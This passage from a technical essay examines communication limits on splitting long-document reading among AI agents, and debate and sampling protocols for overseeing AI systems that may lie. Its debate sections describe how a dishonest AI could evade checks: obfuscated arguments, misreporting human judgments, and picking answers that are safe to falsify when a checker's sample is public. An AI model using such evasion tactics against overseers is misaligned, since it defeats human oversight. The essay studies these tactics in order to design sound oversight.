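Task noise, like reporting loss, depends on the format chosen for the notes, so it is not a communication bound. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the question is which number in a long list is the second smallest. The coordinator can't recover the answer if every worker reports the second smallest number in its own piece, but it always can if every worker reports its two smallest, however long the list is. They had another model rewrite the instructions in this way, which worked better than giving every worker the original question.

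They then compared teams with single models on inputs of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's scores out of 100. Most are percentages of correct answers, but the scores for summaries and open questions measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | One reader | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best size of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 15 | 99 | 100 |
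| Find the k-th smallest or largest number | 9 | 47 | 57 |
| Answer open questions | 56 | 44 | 63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 23 | 15 | 46 |
| Summarise a book | 19 | 16 | 28 |
| Name the hidden speaker in a script | 18 | 4 | 17 |

The last column slightly overstates the team's performance, because Xu and colleagues picked the best size after seeing the results. In further tests, though, trying each size on just five documents was usually enough to find one that did nearly as well.

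Splitting the input into very small pieces often gave worse results than using one reader, but medium-sized pieces gave better results in five of the six tasks. On the number-finding task, the divided team also beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, which scored 33 when it read the whole list. GPT-4o looked up values perfectly at the full length, so splitting that task could not improve its score. All these models date from 2024, so the lengths at which they start to fail are weak evidence about current models.

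Xu and colleagues attribute the result for hidden speakers to dependence between distant parts of the script. The scores fall as the pieces get smaller, which fits that explanation. But a single reader with the whole script was right only 18% of the time, and a team using pieces of 64,000 tokens almost matched it. The experiment doesn't show how much information would have to pass between the pieces, because no version of the team or the single reader did the task well.

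*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team layout. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents talking to each other, and a mixture. All had the same tools and total computing budget. On financial analysis, the team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than the single agent.

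The PlanCraft result shows that splitting up work can hurt performance, but a communication lower bound can't explain why. One agent could hold the whole problem, and the teams had to share the budget that a single agent would have had. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to each agent having fewer tokens for reasoning and using some of those to coordinate. The communication model doesn't limit reasoning, so it can't represent this effect. It is like giving five people twelve minutes each instead of giving one person an hour, when every step of the plan depends on the one before.

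By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors also grew more when nobody checked the agents' results before combining them, by a factor of 17.2 for agents working independently compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. They found that adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it correctly predicted the best layout for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

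### The price of a handoff

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express both sides of this trade-off in one formula. Suppose a task is a chain of L steps, all of which must succeed. A single agent's context grows by k tokens with each step, and every token in it makes a step slightly less reliable. In a team, a new agent takes over after each step and starts from a note of s tokens, but each handoff loses some information because the note is imperfect.

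They measure unreliability as −ln(probability of success), so that the losses from separate steps add up. If each token in the context adds λ to a step's loss, and each handoff adds h, the team does better when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk).

In the paper's illustration, each step adds 400 tokens, a note has 300 tokens, λ is 0.000005 and h is 0.02. With these values, the team outperforms a single model on tasks of 22 steps or more. If λ is zero, so that a long context does no harm, the team never outperforms the single model. The single model is then a trusted reader that can take in everything, and no communication bound exists for such a reader.

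Anchan and Sen argue that this explains why researchers have reached opposite conclusions. Proofs that a single agent can't be outperformed assume that it makes perfect use of its context. By contrast, Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each step to a new agent. Each agent passed on the position of every disk, so the handoffs lost essentially no information.

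In their own test, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, keep the running balance of an account. Some entries reversed a payment or released a hold made three to twelve entries earlier, and identified it only by number. A single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In a team, each agent handled five entries and then wrote a note for the next agent. The single agent got fewer than 3% of entries wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens, and about 71% wrong when it was above 36,000.

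Out of 100 ledgers of each length, the single agent reached the right final balance on 49 with 20 entries, 4 with 50 entries and none with 100 entries. The team got 64, 18 and 10 right. Anchan and Sen had measured the effects of context length and handoffs in separate runs. They used those results to calculate how often each system should get every entry right, excluding percentage fees, and pass on every balance correctly. The observed rates were within nine percentage points of the calculated rates at every length.

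The calculation puts the crossover at about ten entries, but this is untested because the shortest ledgers had 20. The estimate of the loss from the handoff is also too uncertain to rule out zero. Dividing the work clearly improved results on the longest ledgers, but the team still failed on nine out of ten of them.

The kind of material in the context matters as well as its length. In a pilot study, Anchan and Sen placed up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before short arithmetic problems. The same model did the arithmetic about as well as before, but at the greatest length it left out the required answer line about a quarter of the time. In the ledger, by contrast, the agent needed the earlier material to do its work.

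The notes in the ledger test could stay short because no entry referred back more than twelve places. Each note listed the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions, which covered everything a later agent could need. If an entry could reverse any earlier payment, the note would have to list every earlier payment and would grow with the ledger, since later agents couldn't ask the agents that handled those payments. This would be the index problem with a one-way message. Letting agents consult the original ledger would solve it with little extra reading, because every reversal gives the number of the payment it reverses.

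## Does a checker with AI debaters still face the bounds?

The lower bounds assume that no party sees all the data, but in oversight one often does. An AI system that has written a thousand-page safety report can read any page of it, and so can a second AI system that a regulator uses to criticise the report. If the coordinator could trust either system, it could ask whether any two pages conflict. It is less obvious how much help the coordinator can get from a system that can read the whole report but may lie.

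### Faults are easier to prove than soundness

Two contractors must communicate a lot to find out whether their long lists of valves overlap. But an AI system that has seen both lists can prove an overlap by naming a shared valve, which each contractor can check against their own list.

Theorists call such a message a certificate. *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (2008) uses this one as its example. It takes about log n bits for n valves.

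Proving that the lists don't overlap requires on the order of n bits, as *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) notes. The earlier proof for protocols without randomness still works if the certificate counts as part of the conversation.

Inner product mod 2 has no short certificate for either answer. *A Strong Direct Product Theorem for Disjointness* (2009) describes certificates in terms of the table of all possible inputs. The pairs of strings for which Alice and Bob accept a given certificate after a given conversation form a rectangle, and the claimed answer must be right in every cell of it. By Lindsey's lemma, a rectangle A × B in the inner product table whose cells all have the same answer satisfies

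|A| × |B| ≤ √(|A| × |B| × 2^n),

so it has at most 2^n cells. About half of the table's 2^(2n) cells are odd, so it takes about 2^(n−1) rectangles to cover them, and about n − 1 bits to say which one applies. The same is true of the even cells.

An AI system can therefore prove that pages 40 and 812 conflict by giving the two page numbers, which takes 19 bits for a thousand-page report. If the report's two halves are like two long, closely related lists, the system has no comparably short proof that no pages conflict.

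Random checks shorten long proofs, provided the AI system must send its proof before anyone tosses the coins. *Equality, Revisited* (2015) credits Aaronson and Wigderson with a protocol that uses on the order of √n log n bits for both disjointness and inner product. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) gives a version that works as follows for a million valves.

Alice and Bob arrange the valves in 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. For each column, Alice finds the polynomial that equals 1 at the rows where the valve is on her list and 0 at the other rows, and Bob does the same for his list. Multiplying their two polynomials for each column and adding the products would give a single polynomial whose value at each row is the number of shared valves in that row. Neither can compute this polynomial alone, but the AI system can, and it sends them the coefficients. Alice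 checks that the polynomial it sent is zero at all 1,000 rows.

They still need to check that it is the right polynomial. They pick a random number r from several million possibilities, and Bob sends the values of his 1,000 polynomials at r. Alice uses these to calculate what the combined polynomial should equal at r. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime of several million. Two different polynomials of degree below 2,000 agree at fewer than 2,000 points, so a false one passes with probability below 1 in 2,000. For inner product, Alice instead adds up the row totals and checks whether the sum is odd or even.

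The whole exchange takes about 70,000 bits for a million valves. It can't be made much shorter for disjointness, because *Equality, Revisited* gives a lower bound on the order of √n. Klauck's *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity* (2011) gives lower bounds for both problems that hold even if the proof is a quantum state.

### A judge who reads 23 bits

Debate adds a second AI system that also sees everything and argues for the opposite verdict. This makes disjointness easy to check. When one debater claims that the lists don't overlap, the other can refute a false claim by naming a shared valve. If it can't name one that passes the check, the judge accepts the claim, and nobody has to write the long proof.

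Inner product needs another method, because both of its answers take long certificates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, found one that works for any function f that a reasonably small circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. They define debate query complexity, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the data and the debate transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to win every time. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like. They proved that

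DQC(f) ≤ log(number of gates in a circuit for f) + 3.

The method is cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims that a string has even parity and Bob claims odd parity. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit that computes the parity, and Bob points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that gate's two inputs and output. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to the last gate and Alice has written "odd" there. Otherwise Alice wins.

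For example, the string 1011 has odd parity. The circuit combines the first two bits, then combines the result with the third bit, and then with the fourth. The correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Alice needs the last one to be 0, so she might write 1, 1 and 0. Bob points to the second gate, and the judge sees that Alice has combined a 1 with a 1 and written 1 instead of 0. Alice can choose where to put the mistake, but she must make at least one, because if every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final answer would be right.

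Computing the parity of a million bits takes 999,999 such gates. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it, for a total of 23. If the circuit may contain only AND and OR gates, the total is about 25. No method can do much better, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge must read at least log n bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the data. For a million bits, that minimum is 20, or 17 if the judge flips coins and may be wrong a third of the time.

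For inner product and disjointness on million-bit strings, the circuit has about two million gates. The table compares the methods for strings of this length. The last column counts only what the judge reads, and the others count all the communication.

| Claim | Alice and Bob alone, with coins | Certificate, no coins | Certificate, then coins | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sets overlap | Order n | About 20 bits | About 20 bits | 24 bits |
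| The sets don't overlap | Order n | About a million bits | About 70,000 bits | 24 bits |
| The inner product is odd, or is even | Nearly a million bits | About a million bits | About 70,000 bits | 24 bits |

This doesn't contradict the communication bounds. Alice and Bob now both have both strings, and the judge can look up any bit, so the input is no longer split between parties. The debaters still do the work, since Alice writes about two million bits and Bob has to go through them.

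Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can compute anything. A judge who reads on the order of log n bits can then decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in that class. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge has to read when the debaters' computing power is limited.

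For parity, inner product and disjointness, however, an ordinary computer could play either debater, Alice or Bob. These questions are hard only because the data are split up, and anyone who has all the data can answer each one in a few million steps. Debate would make oversight possible if communication were the only obstacle.

There is less evidence about how debate works in practice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive experimental results come from settings where the judge couldn't see the reference material, and considers this barrier artificial. For a thousand-page report the barrier is real, so those experiments are more relevant here than the criticism suggests. But the paper also warns that a lying debater can win by being more convincing. A liar has little opportunity to do this when the judge checks a single gate,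 but plenty when the judge weighs two speeches.

### When neither debater can find the mistake

Cross-examination fails if Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't find her mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime. But Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to choose a range that does, then the right tenth of that range, and so on until he has factored the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Alice can win even though she can't factor the number either and so doesn't know where her mistake is.

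AI safety researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up both in theory and in early experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) presents a protocol designed to avoid it. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, and a human judges the last one. If Alice got the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob was.

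If one of the q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 1/q, and she earns very little.

A dishonest Bob can misuse the same freedom. Suppose an honest Alice has an argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, and they are. Bob announces that exactly one of them is false, and that each is equally likely to be the one. He has declared a true conclusion to be certainly false, yet his probability for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point. To prevent this, the protocol requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

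P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε,

no matter how the mistakes are related. The argument with 100 subclaims has ρ = 100, because the mistakes can be arranged so that they never coincide. (The 2025 version defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026.)

Stability affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose even when it is true, but an honest Bob can still beat it when it is false. The protocol's guarantee is for the average question, so the debaters may still get a small share of questions wrong. The computation that the proof allows Bob also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

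### How many mistakes would overturn the verdict?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, with a guarantee for every question. Alice splits her claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Bob then checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the same way. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. Bob never needs to know which of Alice's answers are wrong.

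In one of their examples, Alice claims that a majority of the published papers on some question support a certain assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, and she says that 66 of them support it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching an error by checking one of them at random. If she says that only 50 support it, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it with one random check is one in 50.

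The measure behind this is fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of Alice's answers a block if reversing all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each answer i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, such that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total:

fbs = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q), where the weights in every block add up to at least 1.

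With 66 supporting papers, every block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a block by itself and needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. An equivalent definition puts the weights on the blocks instead and allows the blocks to overlap. Restricting those weights to zero or one gives ordinary block sensitivity, and Hahn and colleagues estimated a version of that for language tasks.

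Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a block, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/fbs. If the sensitivity is at most ρ in each of the d rounds, Alice is caught in a given debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per split, three rounds and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1/64, so a few hundred debates are enough to catch her almost certainly, even though the full tree of subclaims has 970,299 endpoints.

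Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ, so both protocols favour the same arguments.

Parity is the worst case. Changing any one answer changes the parity, so each answer is a block by itself, every weight must be at least 1, and the total is q. Suppose Alice splits the parity of a million judgments into ten parts, each of those into ten, and so on for six rounds. Bob then catches a mistake with probability one in a million, which is no better than checking one judgment at random, so he has to search all of them to be sure of finding it.

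This differs from the 23-bit case because Bob could find the mistake there by recomputing the total. Here each of the million bits is a human judgment, such as whether a paragraph is misleading, and Bob can't tell which ones Alice has misreported without asking. An older protocol, doubly-efficient debate, reduces the judge's work to a single judgment even for parity. But according to Li and colleagues, it still takes time on the order of q^d, because the debaters have to go through the whole argument.

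Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if asking is the only way to learn about human judgment. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the final questions are different, then being right two thirds of the time requires at least ρ^d/3 judgments. For the parity of a million judgments, that is over 333,000. This is because, however the checker spreads m questions over the tree, Alice can reverse the verdict by misreporting some set of final answers that the checker looks at with probability at most m/ρ^d.

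The worst-case objection is weaker against Li and colleagues' bound than against the communication bounds. The communication bounds show that some input is hard, but it may not be the one the overseer has. Li and colleagues' bound applies to the specific argument Alice presents, so an overseer could calculate ρ for it before asking any questions. The bound still assumes the worst case about where the mistakes are. A checker who knew that Alice usually makes mistakes in the chapter on valves could start there, although Alice might then put them somewhere else.

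### One AI system and a random sample

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and ask what a checker can do with only one system. Their answer depends on a similar condition, that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgments it uses are wrong. According to Li and colleagues, an ε-robust computation has fractional block sensitivity at most about 1/ε.

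In their shortest protocol, the AI system first lists every question it would put to a human, along with the answer it expects. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that these answers lead to its conclusion. Finally, the checker picks 2/ε of the questions at random, puts them to a human and compares the answers. If more than a fraction ε of the list is false, the sample misses every false answer with probability at most

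(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 14%.

If a computation can tolerate 5% wrong answers, 40 judgments are enough for the check, whether the list has ten thousand questions or ten million. Repeating the check makes a miss less likely. The guarantee assumes that the AI system can't break the cryptography and that the checker can write out exactly how the conclusion follows from the judgments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

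Without robustness, a general saving is impossible. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) studies computations that consult an outside source whose answers are random. It proves that no single-prover method lets a checker verify all such computations while consulting the source far less often than the computation does, even if the checker and prover can exchange messages and the prover has limited computing power. A cheating prover can change one answer and do everything else correctly, and the checker can notice this only by asking the source the same question.

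Human judgments aren't random, and the result doesn't apply to a source with enough structure. Chen and colleagues show that one question is enough if the source's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, because a false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere. Alice and Bob used this property to compare their lists of valves, but nobody has found a similar property in human judgment.

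Another approach is to make the answers impossible to fake. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, suppose that whoever gives an answer also signs it digitally. The AI system can then give a short proof that it used only signed answers, and anyone can check this proof without consulting the source again. The proof works even if one wrong answer could change the result. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses signatures in a similar way to prove that a result is right without revealing anything else about the computation. Signing suits databases and pressure gauges, but it saves little human effort when the answers are human judgments, because somebody still has to make and sign each one. A signature also shows only who gave an answer, not whether it is correct.

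If the answers aren't signed, the checker has to keep its sample secret. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that with only a short public setup, no fixed procedure that anyone can follow can verify every robust computation with few questions. Their example is a majority vote, in which the AI system could compute which answers are safe to falsify.

### Should a sound argument survive a few mistakes?

Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgments and would fail if one of those judgments changed. If they are right, the bounds for these fragile arguments matter little, because an overseer shouldn't accept such arguments anyway.

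When human judgments are imprecise, errors add up across claims. Suppose a safety report is sound only if 1,000 claims are all true, and a human judges each one correctly 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 1,000 correctly is about 4 in 100,000, so even an overseer who checked every claim would learn little from the overall verdict.

Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against accidental mistakes. With three people per claim, the chance that all 1,000 majorities are correct rises to about 74%. But it doesn't help against an AI system that lies about what the judges would say. To hide one false claim, the system now has to misreport two of 3,000 answers instead of one of 1,000, so the chance that a random check finds a lie falls slightly, to 1 in 1,500. Chen and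 colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general theory and which real oversight tasks are robust.

Mathematical proofs are the clearest counterexample to the general claim. One wrong step can ruin a proof of a thousand steps, yet people rightly trust proofs because each step can be checked with near certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this and suggest that in future protocols, debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

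Safety is fragile for a different reason. One bad valve among 10,000 can make a chemical plant explode, however well the debaters argue. The claim that the plant is safe therefore has the highest possible sensitivity, because any valve could overturn it. As with certificates, there is an imbalance, since the claim that the plant is unsafe has a sensitivity of only 1. Alice just has to name one bad valve, and Bob just has to check it. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice would lose if she argued from all 10,000 valves that the plant is safe, even if she were right.

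An overseer can still check many such claims, because a fragile verdict is hard to check only if nobody can find the mistakes. If page 40 rates a valve for 10 bar and page 812 has it operating at 16 bar, a debater that has read both pages can point the judge to them, and the judge only has to compare two numbers. Comparing every pair of pages is a lot of work for a person but not for a computer. Checking whether each of a thousand procedures gives operators enough time to react is much harder if that depends on an expert's judgment and neither debater can predict which procedures the expert would reject.

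## Which tasks of reading and judging long documents could inherit the hardness?

A lower bound carries over to a real reading task only if the task has the features that the proof depends on. Four questions are enough to check most tasks:

1. Where is the cut? If one reader can have all the pages that need comparing, no bound applies.
2. What must cross it? A total or a page number is short. The trouble starts when many details on one side might matter, depending on what is on the other.
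3. Would an approximate answer do? If so, a sample may be enough.
4. Can workers ask questions? If so, the bounds for one-way messages no longer apply.

A task that does badly on the first three is hard for readers who each send a single note. If the readers can talk to each other, it stays hard only if it also resembles a problem such as disjointness, where unlimited conversation doesn't help.

Comparing a single reader with a team that splits the text is a better test of whether a task is hard because of communication than a single model's low score on long documents. A model that receives the whole text doesn't need to communicate with another reader, so communication can't explain its mistakes.

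### Finding passages and following references

Finding a passage in a long document is easy to split among several readers, because only the reader whose section contains the passage needs to reply. The split causes trouble only if it divides the passage between two readers, and overlapping their sections by a page or two can prevent that.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a division of labour that suits such questions. The text stays in a programming environment instead of going into the model's prompt. A main model writes code that searches and splits the text, and the code can send pieces to helper models. With this method, GPT-5 correctly answered 91.3% of questions that each drew on several documents from a collection of 1,000. The collection held 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 could read directly.

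Following cross-references in a contract takes several rounds. If clause 5 refers to clause 14, which refers to a schedule, the coordinator has to request them one after another, as in pointer chasing. This takes little communication as long as the coordinator can ask at least as many questions as there are references.

GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI, is a close match. The text lists the links in a network, and the model has to find every point a certain number of links away from a starting point, or every point that links to a given one. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and tested it on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. The model scored 8 out of 100 when it read the text directly, both before and after training. In the recursive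 setup, training raised its score from 30 to 98.

The second type of GraphWalks question matters for contracts because a clause often doesn't mention what overrides it. Clause 14 may apply "notwithstanding clause 5", and someone who has only clause 5 can't know this. So the coordinator has to send clause 5 to every reader and ask whether anything on their pages limits it, which still takes one round of short messages. Checking whether any two clauses conflict is a different task, because the coordinator would have to do the same for every clause.

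### Counting and averaging

If the incidents in a report fall into six categories, each reader can send six totals for the coordinator to add up. For an average, each reader can send a sum and a count. If a rough estimate of a category's share is enough, the readers can work from a sample.

Single models have nevertheless done poorly at counting. *Oolong*, a benchmark by Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), strings together short texts, such as messages that might be spam, each with a date and a user ID. Models must work out, for example, which category is most common, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. At 128,000 tokens, most of the models tested scored below 50 out of 100.

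Supplying the correct category for every item raised scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so classifying the items wasn't the main problem. The models often gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit before it finished reasoning on 45% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%.

Teams of agents do much better than a single model reading the whole document. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, had GPT-5 write a program that gave each item, or group of items, to a separate agent. This design scored 81.4 on 199 Oolong questions about documents of up to four million tokens, while GPT-5 scored 59.2 when given the full text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same design scored 89.8. Part of the improvement comes from documents too long for GPT-5's 272,000-token context window.

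Some of the remaining errors would matter little to an overseer. Oolong's scoring multiplies the credit for a number by 0.75 for every unit of error. In a document with 1,772 items, a count that is off by 18, about 1% of the items, would get less than 1% of the credit.

Dividing the text can also lower accuracy. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on Oolong by itself but only 60.0% in the recursive setup, while DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0 to 42.1%. Both scored lower than in that setup when the helpers could call their own helpers.

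Training reduces this problem. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained their 30-billion-parameter model on Oolong texts of 32,000 tokens and tested it on texts eight times as long. The recursive version's score rose from 32 to 60, while the version that read the whole text directly stayed at 32. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a small trained model that spreads agents over the document did worse than GPT-5.4 on short texts but matched it beyond 40,000 tokens.

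Real records are harder to split among readers. Another part of Oolong uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, and models have to count dice rolls and spells. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later, or decide that it never happened, so two readers might count the same spell twice. On transcripts of about 175,000 tokens, the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7 by itself and 33.3 in the recursive setup, and its best trained version reached 49.5. Readers could avoid double counting by sending a short description of each event near the edge of their pages, so splitting the transcript adds some communication, but not much.

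### Comparing every pair

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also made a variant called OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer is every pair of entries that meets some condition. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when given the whole 32,000-token text at once, 58.0 with one level of helpers, and 76.0 with three. In the 2026 experiments, the 30-billion-parameter model's score in the recursive setup rose from 18 to 75 after training on shorter texts.

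This task is easy to split because the conditions depend on which of six categories each entry belongs to. A reader can send each entry's category in three bits, and a short program can then compare all the pairs. The communication therefore grows only in proportion to the number of entries, even though the number of pairs grows with the square of that number.

Finding contradictions between distant passages is harder, because reducing a passage to one of six categories would lose most of what it might contradict. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) classify tasks by how the number of small judgments they require grows with the size of the collection. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes up to 100 judgments, and finding every contradiction between them takes 4,950 if one checks every pair. They note that prior knowledge or structure in the collection could lower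 that number.

Singhal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks where the number of judgments grows in proportion to the collection's size, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks where the number grows faster.

This measures labour rather than communication, since one model had all the documents, but one of their experiments comes closer to a team that divides the documents among its members. They restricted the model's attention so that it processed each document separately, and only the question and answer could draw on all of them. This made almost no difference on the first group of tasks, but on the second group the loss compared with ordinary attention grew from 27% at 2,000 tokens to 66% at 32,000. The analogy with readers who take separate notes is loose,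 because the model kept a full-length representation of every document and the restriction applied to only a quarter of its layers.

The four questions give a more direct answer. If the thousand-page safety report makes ten claims per page, each half contains 5,000 claims, any of which might conflict with something in the other half. An approximate answer is no use to someone looking for a single conflict. Follow-up questions don't remove the problem either, because checking whether any claim in one half matches the denial of a claim in the other is the disjointness problem.

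Even so, the readers wouldn't need to exchange the whole report. If they could put every claim into a standard form, the protocol for comparing short lists would take a number of bits proportional to the 5,000 claims, while each half of the report has 250,000 words. The hardness this task could inherit is therefore proportional to the number of claims that might conflict, which still requires more bits than a few fifty-word notes can hold.

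Putting claims into a standard form is the difficult part. Regrouping them by valve instead is also difficult, because a passage may not name the valve it affects.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested whether models can learn such strategies on five of Singhal and colleagues' harder tasks, including finding contradictions in a million tokens of medical claims. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 7.9 out of 100 when it read the text directly and 19.1 in the recursive setup. Training by trial and error hardly changed the recursive average, which was 18.7 with one set of practice tasks and 20.8 with another. The average rose to 39.8 when the model was trained on worked examples that followed a division of labour devised by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5.

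The training methods differed in other ways, but this fits Harth's suspicion that most of the difficulty lies in finding the decomposition. The scores come from a mid-sized model, so they don't show how well the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

### Summaries

A summary is short, so not much has to reach the coordinator, and many different summaries are acceptable. But the importance of a detail may depend on what comes later. The reader of chapter 2 might leave out a minor character who turns out in chapter 30 to be the murderer. A second round fixes this, because the coordinator can draft a summary and ask each reader what the draft is missing.

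The experimental results are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that using medium-sized pieces of text improved book summaries. On a set of long-form writing tasks for experts, graded against checklists, Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.2 alone and 53.1 in the recursive setup. The version trained on worked examples scored 71.2. The inputs for these writing tasks averaged only about 31,000 tokens, so the scores reflect how well the model organised its work more than any need to divide the text.

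Summaries are also a poor substitute for the original when the question comes later. In the test with 1,000 documents, an agent that kept condensing what it had read answered 70.5% of the questions, about 20 percentage points less than the recursive setup. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, did the condensing, which may account for some of the gap.

### Claims about a whole novel

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduces NoCha, a benchmark that tests whether models understand entire novels. People who had read recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is nearly identical but false. A model sees one claim at a time and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

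The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right. Human readers correctly judged 97.4% of a sample of 152 individual claims, which is best compared with GPT-4o's accuracy of about 77% on individual claims. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Comparing the kinds of claims that readers wrote is more informative. For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book someone would need to check the claims. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs, 39.7% needed a longer passage, and 47.9% needed the whole book. Six commercial models averaged 59.8%, 47.6% and 41.6% on these three groups.

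Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the 50 excerpts that best matched each claim's wording, about 17% of a book on average. The model then got 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs right but 41.4% of those that required the whole book. The first group had only about 15 pairs and the second had 58.

A claim can depend on the whole book and still take little communication to check. To check that a character never leaves the country, someone has to read every chapter, but each reader can answer in one bit. Other claims are harder because a reader may not know which details matter. Early in the mystery *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect*, the narrator mentions that the inspiration for the book would come from a drink with a certain writer, who later dies of poison. One of the false claims is that there is no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11. Someone who has only the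 opening chapters would have no reason to put the drink in their notes, but they can find it immediately if the coordinator tells them about the poison.

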